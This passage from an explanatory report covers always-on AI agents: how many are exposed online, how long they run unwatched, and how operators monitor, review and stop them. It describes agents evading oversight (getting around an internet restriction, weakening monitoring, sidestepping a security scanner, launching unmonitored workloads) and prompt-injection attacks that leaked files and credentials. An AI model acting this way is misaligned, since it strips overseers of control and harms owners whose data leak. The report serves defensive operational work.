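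Other counts soon followed. Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that the security company Bitsight saw more than 30,000 installations over 13 days. Techzine reported a count of more than 40,000 from another company, SecurityScorecard. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) then gave a much higher count from SecurityScorecard and noted that lower ones had appeared the same day. Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* says one outlet later saw SecurityScorecard's live dashboard pass 220,000. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list with even more entries but says little about how its makers compiled it.

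| Who counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | January 27 to February 8 | Over 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, early figure | By February 12 | Over 40,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, later figure | February 12 | Over 135,000 |
| SecurityScorecard's dashboard | Later, undated | Over 220,000 |
| Public list | Undated | 250,586 |
| Censys data | March 31 | 63,070 |

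These numbers can't be added together, because the scans covered the same internet and must have found many of the same machines. They also measure different things. Censys scanned on a single day and searched only for the project's two earlier names, so it could have missed installations that had already changed to "OpenClaw." Bitsight collected sightings over almost two weeks. A list that keeps old entries will keep growing even as people switch off their agents, and a cloud machine that changes its address may appear on it twice. This could explain some of the very high figures, but the published accounts don't include enough detail to confirm it.

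The last row is probably the most reliable. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that all 63,070 machines answered a scan on the day of the count. The article describes a sharp fall since February, which is true when compared with the higher February counts, but the number is also nearly three times what Censys found in January.

Most of the exposed panels Censys found still asked for a secret token, so finding one was usually not enough to use the agent. A token offers less protection if the software has a known flaw, and Techzine reports that most of the installations in SecurityScorecard's data were older than the January 29 version, which fixed several serious flaws. Penligent cites about 15,200 installations that appeared to let an attacker run programs on the machine. That is far fewer than 135,000, but it is the more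 important figure for owners. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels on January 25, and it lists access to credentials among the consequences.

The companies also disagree about whose fault this was. Censys says OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, which would mean its owners exposed it to the internet themselves. SecurityScorecard says it accepts connections from the whole network by default. The companies may have tested different versions or installation methods.

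None of the scans can measure what share of OpenClaw agents are exposed, because a properly hidden agent doesn't respond to them. They also don't cover Dots or other agents that a large company hosts behind its own login page.

### How long agents work without a person

A scan can find an agent but can't show what it is doing. The company that supplies the model can see more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and then fell slightly.

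These are turns in interactive sessions, which a person starts and usually follows, so they are a poor guide to how long an always-on agent runs unwatched. For an unattended agent, the time between human checks matters more than the length of a run. Baeke's news agent runs for only a few minutes a day, so by run length it would look less independent than a long coding job, but it could run every morning for a month without anyone checking its work.

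The same study looked at 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgments from the text of each call. When Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares for human involvement are probably lower. Claude judged that 67 percent of calls on the most complex tasks involved a person, compared with 87 percent on the simplest.

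Some of these calls clearly came from always-on agents. Claude rated one group, health checks on computer systems during heartbeats, 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Another group, agents that watch email and alert someone to urgent messages, scored 7.5 and 1.7.

That is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that much unattended work is routine. But Anthropic scored each call separately and can't tell which calls belong to the same agent. Reading an email and writing a note are each low-risk, but an agent that reads a malicious email and then saves a false note can do harm that may not appear until a later session.

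Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive coding sessions. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The report excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity" and can't yet measure. This excluded use would include most unattended agents.

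### How often people step in

According to the February study, new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving every step to watching for trouble. This seems plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

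Someone who isn't there can't make that trade. About 17 percent of the interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Multiplied by the interruption rates, that share means a person stopped an agent for something that might have wasted time or money in roughly one turn in 65 to 120. The rate wouldn't apply to heartbeats, which are much simpler than coding turns. Still, people at keyboards evidently stop many small overruns that never become bug reports.

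Claude also paused with questions more often than people interrupted it. In 12 percent of these pauses it needed credentials or access, and in 11 percent it requested approval. Someone watching the session can answer in a few seconds, but nobody would answer during an unattended overnight run.

Approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, even when someone is present. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips these requests. The approval rate could be high simply because nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one request with an obviously dangerous command.

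Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also making the case for its automatic checker. But the artificial conditions don't easily explain the decline over a session, since they also applied at the start. The decline supports the worry about consent fatigue and suggests that a studio owner who finds 60 requests waiting in the morning will not read the last ones very closely.

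The evidence from attended coding therefore applies only in part to unattended agents. Approval habits probably apply to an owner clearing an overnight queue. Interruption rates don't, because they depend on somebody watching. Error rates may not either, because software engineers can test what an agent produces, but an owner can't test whether an email to a client was tactful.

### Load on shared services

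An agent can also affect people who have never used it. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers, on top of an existing limit for each five-hour period. The company said some people were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One of them had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

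The notice *New Weekly Usage Limits for Claude Code Subscription Users* lists round-the-clock use among the things "affecting system capacity for all users." It also cites account sharing and the resale of access, so continuous agents weren't the only cause.

An agent that works steadily day and night is more likely to reach the weekly limit than the five-hour limit, which a person can hit by working intensely for an afternoon. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, reports that Anthropic permanently doubled the five-hour allowance in May 2026 but raised the weekly one only temporarily, and warned in August that capacity might be tight. From September 14 the weekly allowance was 25 percent above the old standard, which Reece (2026) noted was a 17 percent cut from what subscribers had at the time. In October Anthropic removed the five-hour limit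 for verified subscribers to its top plan but left the weekly limit unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, an always-on agent, on their ordinary plans. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes the company as saying that such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems." OpenClaw's founders accused it of locking out open-source software. The Decoder points out that a flat monthly fee doesn't suit an agent that never stops, so Anthropic also had a financial reason for the change. Anthropic later planned to charge separately for agents built with its developer kit, but *Anthropic "pauses" token-based billing for its Claude Agent SDK* reports that it postponed this after complaints about the cost.

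GitHub has had similar trouble. It began work in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its existing scale. In a post that Enggist reproduces, Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, attributed this mainly to a sharp rise in software development by agents since December. GitHub also paused new subscriptions to individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, because long parallel sessions were using far more computing power than it had designed the plans for. In May, GitHub (2026) counted nine incidents that degraded its services.

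The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* cites an unofficial estimate that GitHub was fully working only 85.51 percent of the time over 90 days, which means at least some part of it was failing for an average of about three and a half hours a day. *The Pulse* also asks why the same load hasn't broken other companies' services, a fair question given that GitHub has an interest in blaming demand instead of its own engineering. GitHub's figures for agent traffic also include agents working with a programmer present.

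Even an idle agent can contribute to this sort of failure through routine checks. Suppose 100,000 agents each check a service for news every half hour. Spread evenly, that is about 56 requests a second, a small load for a large service. But people tend to schedule tasks at round times. If all the agents check in the first minute of each half hour, the service gets about 1,670 requests a second during that minute. If it slows down, the requests fail, and each agent tries three more times, the load could reach 6,700 a second just when the service is least able to handle it. Programmers who don't use agents would then be unable to save their work too.

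Engineers call this a retry storm. After two outages in August, Fedorov wrote in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* that GitHub was adding limits on retries between its internal services to prevent such storms. An agent's operator can help prevent them by scheduling each heartbeat at a random minute and making the agent wait longer after every failed attempt.

An agent's heartbeat, its scheduled check for work, uses the same processors as a person's question, even when it finds nothing to do. An owner who pays a flat fee has little reason to make the agent check less often. When the processors are full, the model provider has to slow responses or tighten usage limits for all customers, including those who don't run idle agents. No provider has published how much of its load comes from agents with nothing to do.

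### What surveys can show

Surveys can collect information missing from a provider's logs, such as whether a company knows which agents it has. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and, according to Anthropic, found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people. But the survey predates most always-on products, and people who build agents may not know about agents their colleagues have forgotten.

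Surveys about incidents are harder to interpret because the answers depend on the wording. If the question covers suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, a security manager who suspects that an agent read the wrong folder can truthfully answer yes. "Incident" can also cover anything from an unnecessary email to a deleted database.

A security vendor that sponsors a survey has a reason to prefer broad definitions, because a large number helps it sell its products. People who already worry about agents may also be more likely to respond. The answers could still be true, but a reader would need the exact question to know what a percentage means.

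A survey that asks companies whether they have had an incident counts companies instead of agents. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of causing an incident in a year, and incidents are independent, a company with 100 agents has a 63 percent chance of at least one that year. Most companies could therefore report an incident whether each agent rarely causes one or a few agents fail constantly.

Survey answers about retiring agents are also easy to overstate, since a company without a formal process may still switch off its old agents. Asking about unknown agents is more useful, because a company can't limit, monitor or retire an agent it doesn't know about. But an "unknown agent" could be anything from an employee's meeting assistant to a program with access to the customer database.

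### Failures per agent-hour

Owners would benefit most from knowing how often an unattended agent fails per hour of running, but nobody seems to have published that rate. The case reports describe some failures without giving the hours run, and a survey that counts companies records neither failures nor hours. Anthropic has a huge record of activity, but it can't reliably group its customers' requests into sessions, so it can't add up the hours either.

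An hourly failure rate also depends on which hours are counted. An agent that runs for five minutes a day is in service for 720 hours in a 30-day month but runs for only 2.5 of them. If it fails once that month, its rate is either one failure per 720 hours in service or one per 2.5 hours of running time. Failures per run might be a better measure for an agent that is mostly idle. Hours in service make more sense for the risk from standing access, since an attacker can use a stolen key while the agent is idle.

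If a group of agents ran for a total of 30,000 hours without a failure, that would be good evidence that they fail less than once per 10,000 hours. Forty-two agents would reach that total in a month, and a company that hosts agents for its customers has far more than 42. Finding the failures would be harder than accumulating the hours, because someone would have to check the runs that ended with a message of success.

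## How operators monitor and stop unattended agents, and how well it works

Clients rarely complain about a missing invoice, so if the design studio's agent stops billing them, the owner may not find out until she runs short of money. She needs alarms that don't depend on complaints.

### What to watch

An operator needs to know whether the agent is running, whether it is making progress, what it spends, what it accesses or creates, and whether its results are right. The table gives an example alarm for each. The thresholds would suit a small studio, but an operator should measure the agent's normal activity for a few weeks before choosing her own.

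| What to watch | Signal | Threshold | Example it would catch | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | A message at the end of each heartbeat | None for 75 minutes | The model subscription has expired | The agent wakes on time but does nothing useful |
| Progress | Age of the oldest unfinished event | One hour | No run has handled a client's approval | The agent marks an event as finished without billing anyone |
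| Spending | Token cost, as counted by the harness | $10 in one run | A retry loop | Many runs each waste a dollar |
| Access | Activity logs of the connected services | Any deletion, new key or large server | The DN42 agent's five servers | Harmful use of a permitted action |
| Results | Each draft compared with the client's quote | Any difference | A bill for the wrong amount | A job that never led to a draft |

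Companies that process data already check results automatically. Snowflake's *Trigger actions when a data quality check fails* describes a feature that can start a task or hold back later updates when data fail a test. An ordinary program could similarly hold any draft invoice that differs from the quote, but it would not catch an invoice that matches an incorrect quote.

The owner has to judge the tone of the agent's emails herself, and a small sample can miss the bad ones. If 5 percent of the emails are bad, reading ten at random gives her a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one, and reading thirty gives her a 79 percent chance.

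### Crashed agents and busy ones

A crashed agent is easier to detect than one that runs normally but achieves nothing. After a crash, the messages stop, which a very simple program can detect. An agent that achieves nothing still writes to its logs and uses tokens, and it may repeatedly report success. To detect that failure, a monitor needs some record of what the agent should have achieved.

A crashed agent can't report its own crash, and neither can a monitor that crashed with it. The usual solution is a dead man's switch, a timer that runs on a different machine, preferably with a different provider. The agent sends the timer a message at the end of each heartbeat, and the timer raises an alarm if a message doesn't arrive on time.

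The timer shouldn't go off after every missed heartbeat. Suppose one heartbeat in 100 fails for some harmless reason, such as a brief network fault. With 48 heartbeats a day, a timer that goes off after a single miss would give the owner a false alarm about every two days. One that waits for two misses in a row would do so about once in seven months, if the failures are independent. Waiting for the second miss also delays the alarm when the agent really crashes. If it crashes just after its 2:00 a.m. heartbeat, a 75-minute timer goes off at 3:15.

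An outside monitor can also miss a failure if the wrong part of the system sends the message. When the personal agent in *The Container That Forgot to Stop* lost its model subscription, its own timer kept waking it. If that timer had sent the messages, the monitor would have raised no alarm. Messages sent only after successful model calls would have stopped at once.

Anthropic had a similar design problem with Cowork, its agent for office work on a user's own computer. It originally ran the agent loop inside a virtual machine, so the whole product was unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic kept running commands in the virtual machine but moved the loop outside it, so the agent can still respond and help find the fault, according to *How we contain Claude across products*.

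It is hard to tell an idle agent from a stuck one. Every night, the studio could send the agent an approval email from a dummy client. An ordinary program would check that a draft invoice for the right amount appears within half an hour, then delete it. This costs little and tests everything from the inbox to the billing software, but it wouldn't reveal a problem that affects only one real client.

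### Activity logs and billing data

InfoQ reports that CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records a new server or a model call within minutes, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in the billing data. AWS Budgets, which can restrict an account once spending passes a threshold, relies on the same delayed data, so it may act only after the money is spent.

InfoQ recommends setting up alerts for new servers, new templates and model calls before giving an agent its first credential. In the DN42 case, an alert on the first large server could have reached the operator within minutes. A ten-minute delay would have cost about $45 at the average rate of the $6,531 bill.

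Activity alarms need more carefully chosen thresholds than billing alarms. Thirty model calls might cost 30 cents or $60, depending on how much context each one includes, and an alert on every call would be useless for an agent that makes hundreds a day. An operator also has to decide in advance which actions to watch. Billing data arrive late, but they include charges from services the operator didn't think to watch, so billing alarms are a good backup.

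### The invoice agent in a retry loop

Suppose a client approves a brochure at 2:10 a.m. on a Saturday, and the billing software returns an error whenever the agent tries to create the draft invoice. The agent retries every 24 seconds. Its prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each attempt, and the model can read up to 400,000 tokens at once. In this example, input costs $5 per million tokens, without caching.

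The table shows when each alarm would go off if nothing had stopped the loop before then.

| Alarm | Time | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 billing requests in ten minutes, in a log that runs five minutes late | Saturday, 2:23 a.m. | $6 |
| More than $10 in one run, by the harness's count | Saturday, 2:27 a.m. | $10 |
| Approval unfinished after an hour | Saturday, 3:10 a.m. | $117 |
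| No completed heartbeat for 75 minutes | Saturday, 3:15 a.m. | $136 |
| Billing data, a day late | Sunday, 2:10 a.m. | $7,000 |
| No alarm, and the owner returns to work | Monday, 9:00 a.m. | $16,300 |

The activity alarm comes first. The heartbeat alarm works here only if the stuck run prevents heartbeats from starting. If heartbeats run separately from the stuck run, they finish normally and the outside timer never detects the loop.

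An alarm should notify the owner and also trigger a stop mechanism, a way to halt the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. If the 2:23 alert only sends a text message and the owner sleeps until eight, the loop will have cost about $1,560 by the time she reads it. The harness could end the run as soon as the alarm goes off, or the spending count could serve as a cap that blocks further calls at $10.

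A harness rule that ended any run after five identical errors in a row would stop this one even earlier, before 2:12, at a cost of 23 cents. But the rule wouldn't catch every loop, because an agent that rewords its request each time may get a slightly different error.

### Stopping an agent in the right order

Ending the run may not solve the problem, because the client's approval is still unfinished in the event inbox. The next worker could pick it up, start a new run with a new budget, and hit the same error.

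For this reason, the operator should first **pause new runs** by switching off the timers, stopping the workers that take events from the inbox, and preventing other agents from waking this one. The inbox should keep accepting events so that an approval that arrives during the repair isn't lost.

The operator can then **end the current run**. The command should go to the harness or the machine, because a message to the model may have no effect. Summer Yue repeatedly messaged her OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email, but it continued until she ended the program.

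The agent still has access after the run ends, so the next step is to **revoke its credentials**. Cancelling only the current access token isn't enough if the software can use a refresh token to get another. Some services accept an access token until it expires, even after the owner has withdrawn permission, so she should check that the agent's requests fail. Revoking access is much easier if the agent has its own credentials. Cowork gives each session a limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's login.

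**Shutting down what the agent created** can take longer. The agent may have rented servers, started background programs, scheduled jobs or launched other agents, and these can keep running after the model stops. The two programs that the agent Ash started in *Agents of Chaos* didn't need a model to run. If the agent had its own cloud account, the operator can check it for anything left over. She should copy the logs before deleting the machine, or she may never find out what happened.

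The last step is to **check half-finished work**, because an action can succeed even when it returns an error. The billing software might have saved a draft each time and then failed to confirm it, which would have left the studio with 33 copies of the brochure invoice by 2:23. The owner has to remove any duplicates and deal with the original approval before she restarts the agent.

This order suits a runaway loop. But if an agent is deleting client files, revoking its access first may save more of them, even if that leaves other work in a mess. And if a thief has copied the agent's key, ending the agent's run won't stop the thief from using it.

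### How fast a stop can be

On September 20, 2026, an internal research agent at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access. Arntz (2026), in *OpenAI pauses work on top AI models*, reports that the monitoring system raised a high-priority alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for about another two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand.

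That agent was in training, but a customer's always-on agent could fail the same way. Slow detection causes nearly all of the loss in the studio's weekend example, whereas here more than nine-tenths of the time passed after the alert. Testing the alarms alone therefore doesn't show an operator how quickly she can stop an agent. She could measure that by starting a harmless loop on purpose and timing how long it takes to stop.

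By November, OpenAI had a faster mechanism. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is the company's own figure for its own jobs, and it excludes the time needed to notice the problem and give the order.

Thirty-five seconds is quick enough to limit most runaway bills. The accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in under an hour would have spent only about $490 in that time. But 35 seconds is too slow to stop an action like the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop programs the agent has already started.

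### How OpenAI restricts and watches its agents

A dot's permissions depend on who started the work. Riley reports that when a dot looks for ways to help without having been given a task, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it can't send messages or change anything in them.

Restricting the agent to read-only access to apps is a sensible strict limit here, because the owner hasn't asked for the work and may not know about it. The agent can still do useful things, such as finding a forgotten bill. But read-only access doesn't protect it from false information, since it could read a misleading email and rely on it later.

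According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company's agents, called dots, need approval from a separate check called auto-review before taking any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information. Another system monitors the agent and can pause or stop it over a safety concern. Owners can also write their own rules.

These safeguards mostly concern harmful actions. If an agent quietly stops sending invoices, a safety monitor might not flag it, because the agent has done nothing dangerous. The studio would still need its own alert for missing work. OpenAI also tells users to review consequential work themselves.

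OpenAI has previewed specialist dots for companies, each with one defined job, such as processing invoices. Each dot has its own identity and credentials, as NIST recommends.

In November 2026, OpenAI described how it secures persistent agents such as OpenClaw inside the company. It combines sandboxing, auto-review, a separate identity for agents, and observability, which means collecting enough records to see what an agent is doing. It also uses trusted control-plane services, which manage other programs, for example by starting them, giving them credentials and shutting them down. These services need to be trusted because a stop mechanism is of little use if the agent can edit it.

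In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring during two internal coding tasks, and neither run stopped automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*. OpenAI says auto-review now blocks such attempts. It monitors Codex from within the service that handles requests to the model, where the agent can't directly change the monitoring.

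A well-placed monitor can still miss work that happens elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that some monitored agents started other workloads that had no monitoring. OpenAI intends to automatically stop any workload that lacks a valid safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that its safeguards are adequate), but has given no timetable. Smaller operators could apply the same idea by issuing credentials only to programs that are connected to their monitors.

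### What Anthropic learned from containment

Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort into containment, which limits what an agent can do instead of judging each action. For example, keeping passwords out of the agent's environment works equally well against a careless user, a model's mistake or an attacker. Anthropic says that a tight enough boundary lets an agent run unattended, without approval for each action.

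The account covers Anthropic's chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork, which aren't strictly always-on cloud agents. But the company describes several failures in detail, and the same designs could fail in the same way when left running unattended overnight.

An outside researcher got Cowork to leak files through an approved address. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because Cowork has to contact them. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload other documents to those servers with an attacker's key, which put the documents in the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second filter that accepts only the session's own token.

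An alarm for unusual addresses would have missed the upload too. Anthropic similarly says that when an agent follows hostile instructions in a tool result, the log may later contain only a successful, authorised call. An operator therefore needs to restrict both which addresses an agent can reach and what it can do there.

Containment can also interfere with monitoring. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contained the agent also blocked the software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. With an always-on agent, the time until somebody retrieves those logs adds to the detection delay.

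### How well automatic review works

OpenAI's Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode both use one model to judge another model's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the OpenAI system with 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

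Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. Overall, Trębacz and colleagues report about 200 times fewer stops. The system therefore saves a lot of time, but these figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

The studio's invoicing agent would also need review for a much larger share of its useful actions than a coding agent would. A coding agent can do most of its work on files in a sandbox, but an invoicing agent has to read mail, change billing records and write to clients.

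Anthropic has published more evidence on accuracy, mostly from coding sessions. It reports that in an experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode had let through, so adding their judgment to the automatic check would have stopped few extra commands.

Auto mode still missed 11 percent of the commands. At that rate, an always-on agent that attempted one dangerous command a month would have about a 75 percent chance of getting at least one through within a year, assuming the chance of a miss is independent each time. A second safeguard, such as a credential that can't delete data, would make a miss much less harmful.

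Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into recordings of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of all the attacks, down from 12 percent. Some attacks came from a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't just memorisation of known examples. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

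The most disputed result concerns prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review.

A month later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a blog post by the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent in a small sample against one of the models that had scored zero.

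Both results can be true. Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older Claude model, while wunderwuzzi set out to beat auto mode. Trajectory Labs also looked for irreversible harm, such as stolen data or fraud, while wunderwuzzi counted an attack as successful when it ran code. The zero result in the commissioned test isn't a reliable estimate of the risk from an attacker who studies an operator's particular agent. The test also repeated each scenario ten times, which provides less evidence than 720 different attacks would.

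Checking actions one at a time can also miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something nobody would approve. OpenAI came to this conclusion after an internal model worked around a security scanner in several steps. The company paused the model's internal use and added monitoring that follows the whole run. At the studio, an agent might open the client list, copy it into a document and share the document with a contractor. Each action could be routine, so the reviewer has to see all three to recognise the leak.

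Evidence about agents that can change live systems is thin. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that help run networks and cloud services, found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings or act continuously without a person. An always-on agent that can write to its owner's accounts is in the less studied group.

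### Approval, automatic review or strict limits

People who build agents disagree about how much an operator should rely on each kind of control. Approving every action works best when the actions are rare, important and easy to understand. The studio's owner may know that a client is in a dispute and shouldn't be billed this week. If nothing in the mailbox mentions the dispute, neither the agent nor an automatic reviewer could take it into account.

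The main drawback of requiring approval is that it takes the operator's time and attention, and overnight work has to wait until she is available. Consent fatigue also makes people less careful about each approval, but they may be better at judging plans. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they do read plans. For an unattended agent, deciding on one plan in the evening is also more practical than making 60 decisions the next morning.

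Automatic review works best when an agent takes many varied actions that nobody could list beforehand. It works equally well at any hour, and Anthropic's classifier didn't get worse during long sessions. At Anthropic, it stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload had failed. In another case, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. An operator might have forgotten to write a rule against either action.

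Its main weakness is that it will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker can look for those errors. It also can't completely remove the need for a person. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so an agent left alone overnight could wait until morning. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

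Strict limits set in advance work best when the possible damage is serious and the agent doesn't need the ability that would cause it. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending out AWS credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have prevented this, because the instructions came from the user and a reviewer had no obvious reason to object.

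Such limits take work to set up and prevent some useful tasks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users may switch to full access and lose the protection altogether. That is a good argument against limits that block ordinary work, but a weaker one against limits on actions the agent never needs to take.

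OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their products' names suggest. OpenAI puts its automatic reviewer at the edge of a sandbox, and Anthropic says that defences in the model aren't enough on their own. Operators still have to decide how much to leave to the reviewer. For an always-on agent, strict limits should probably come first, because they work even if everyone is asleep and the reviewer makes a mistake.

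The studio could give its agent a billing credential that lets it create draft invoices but not send or delete anything. Automatic review could check routine emails to clients overnight, and the owner could approve the invoices in the morning. If there were none to approve, she would still need an alarm to know whether the clients had been quiet or the agent had stopped.
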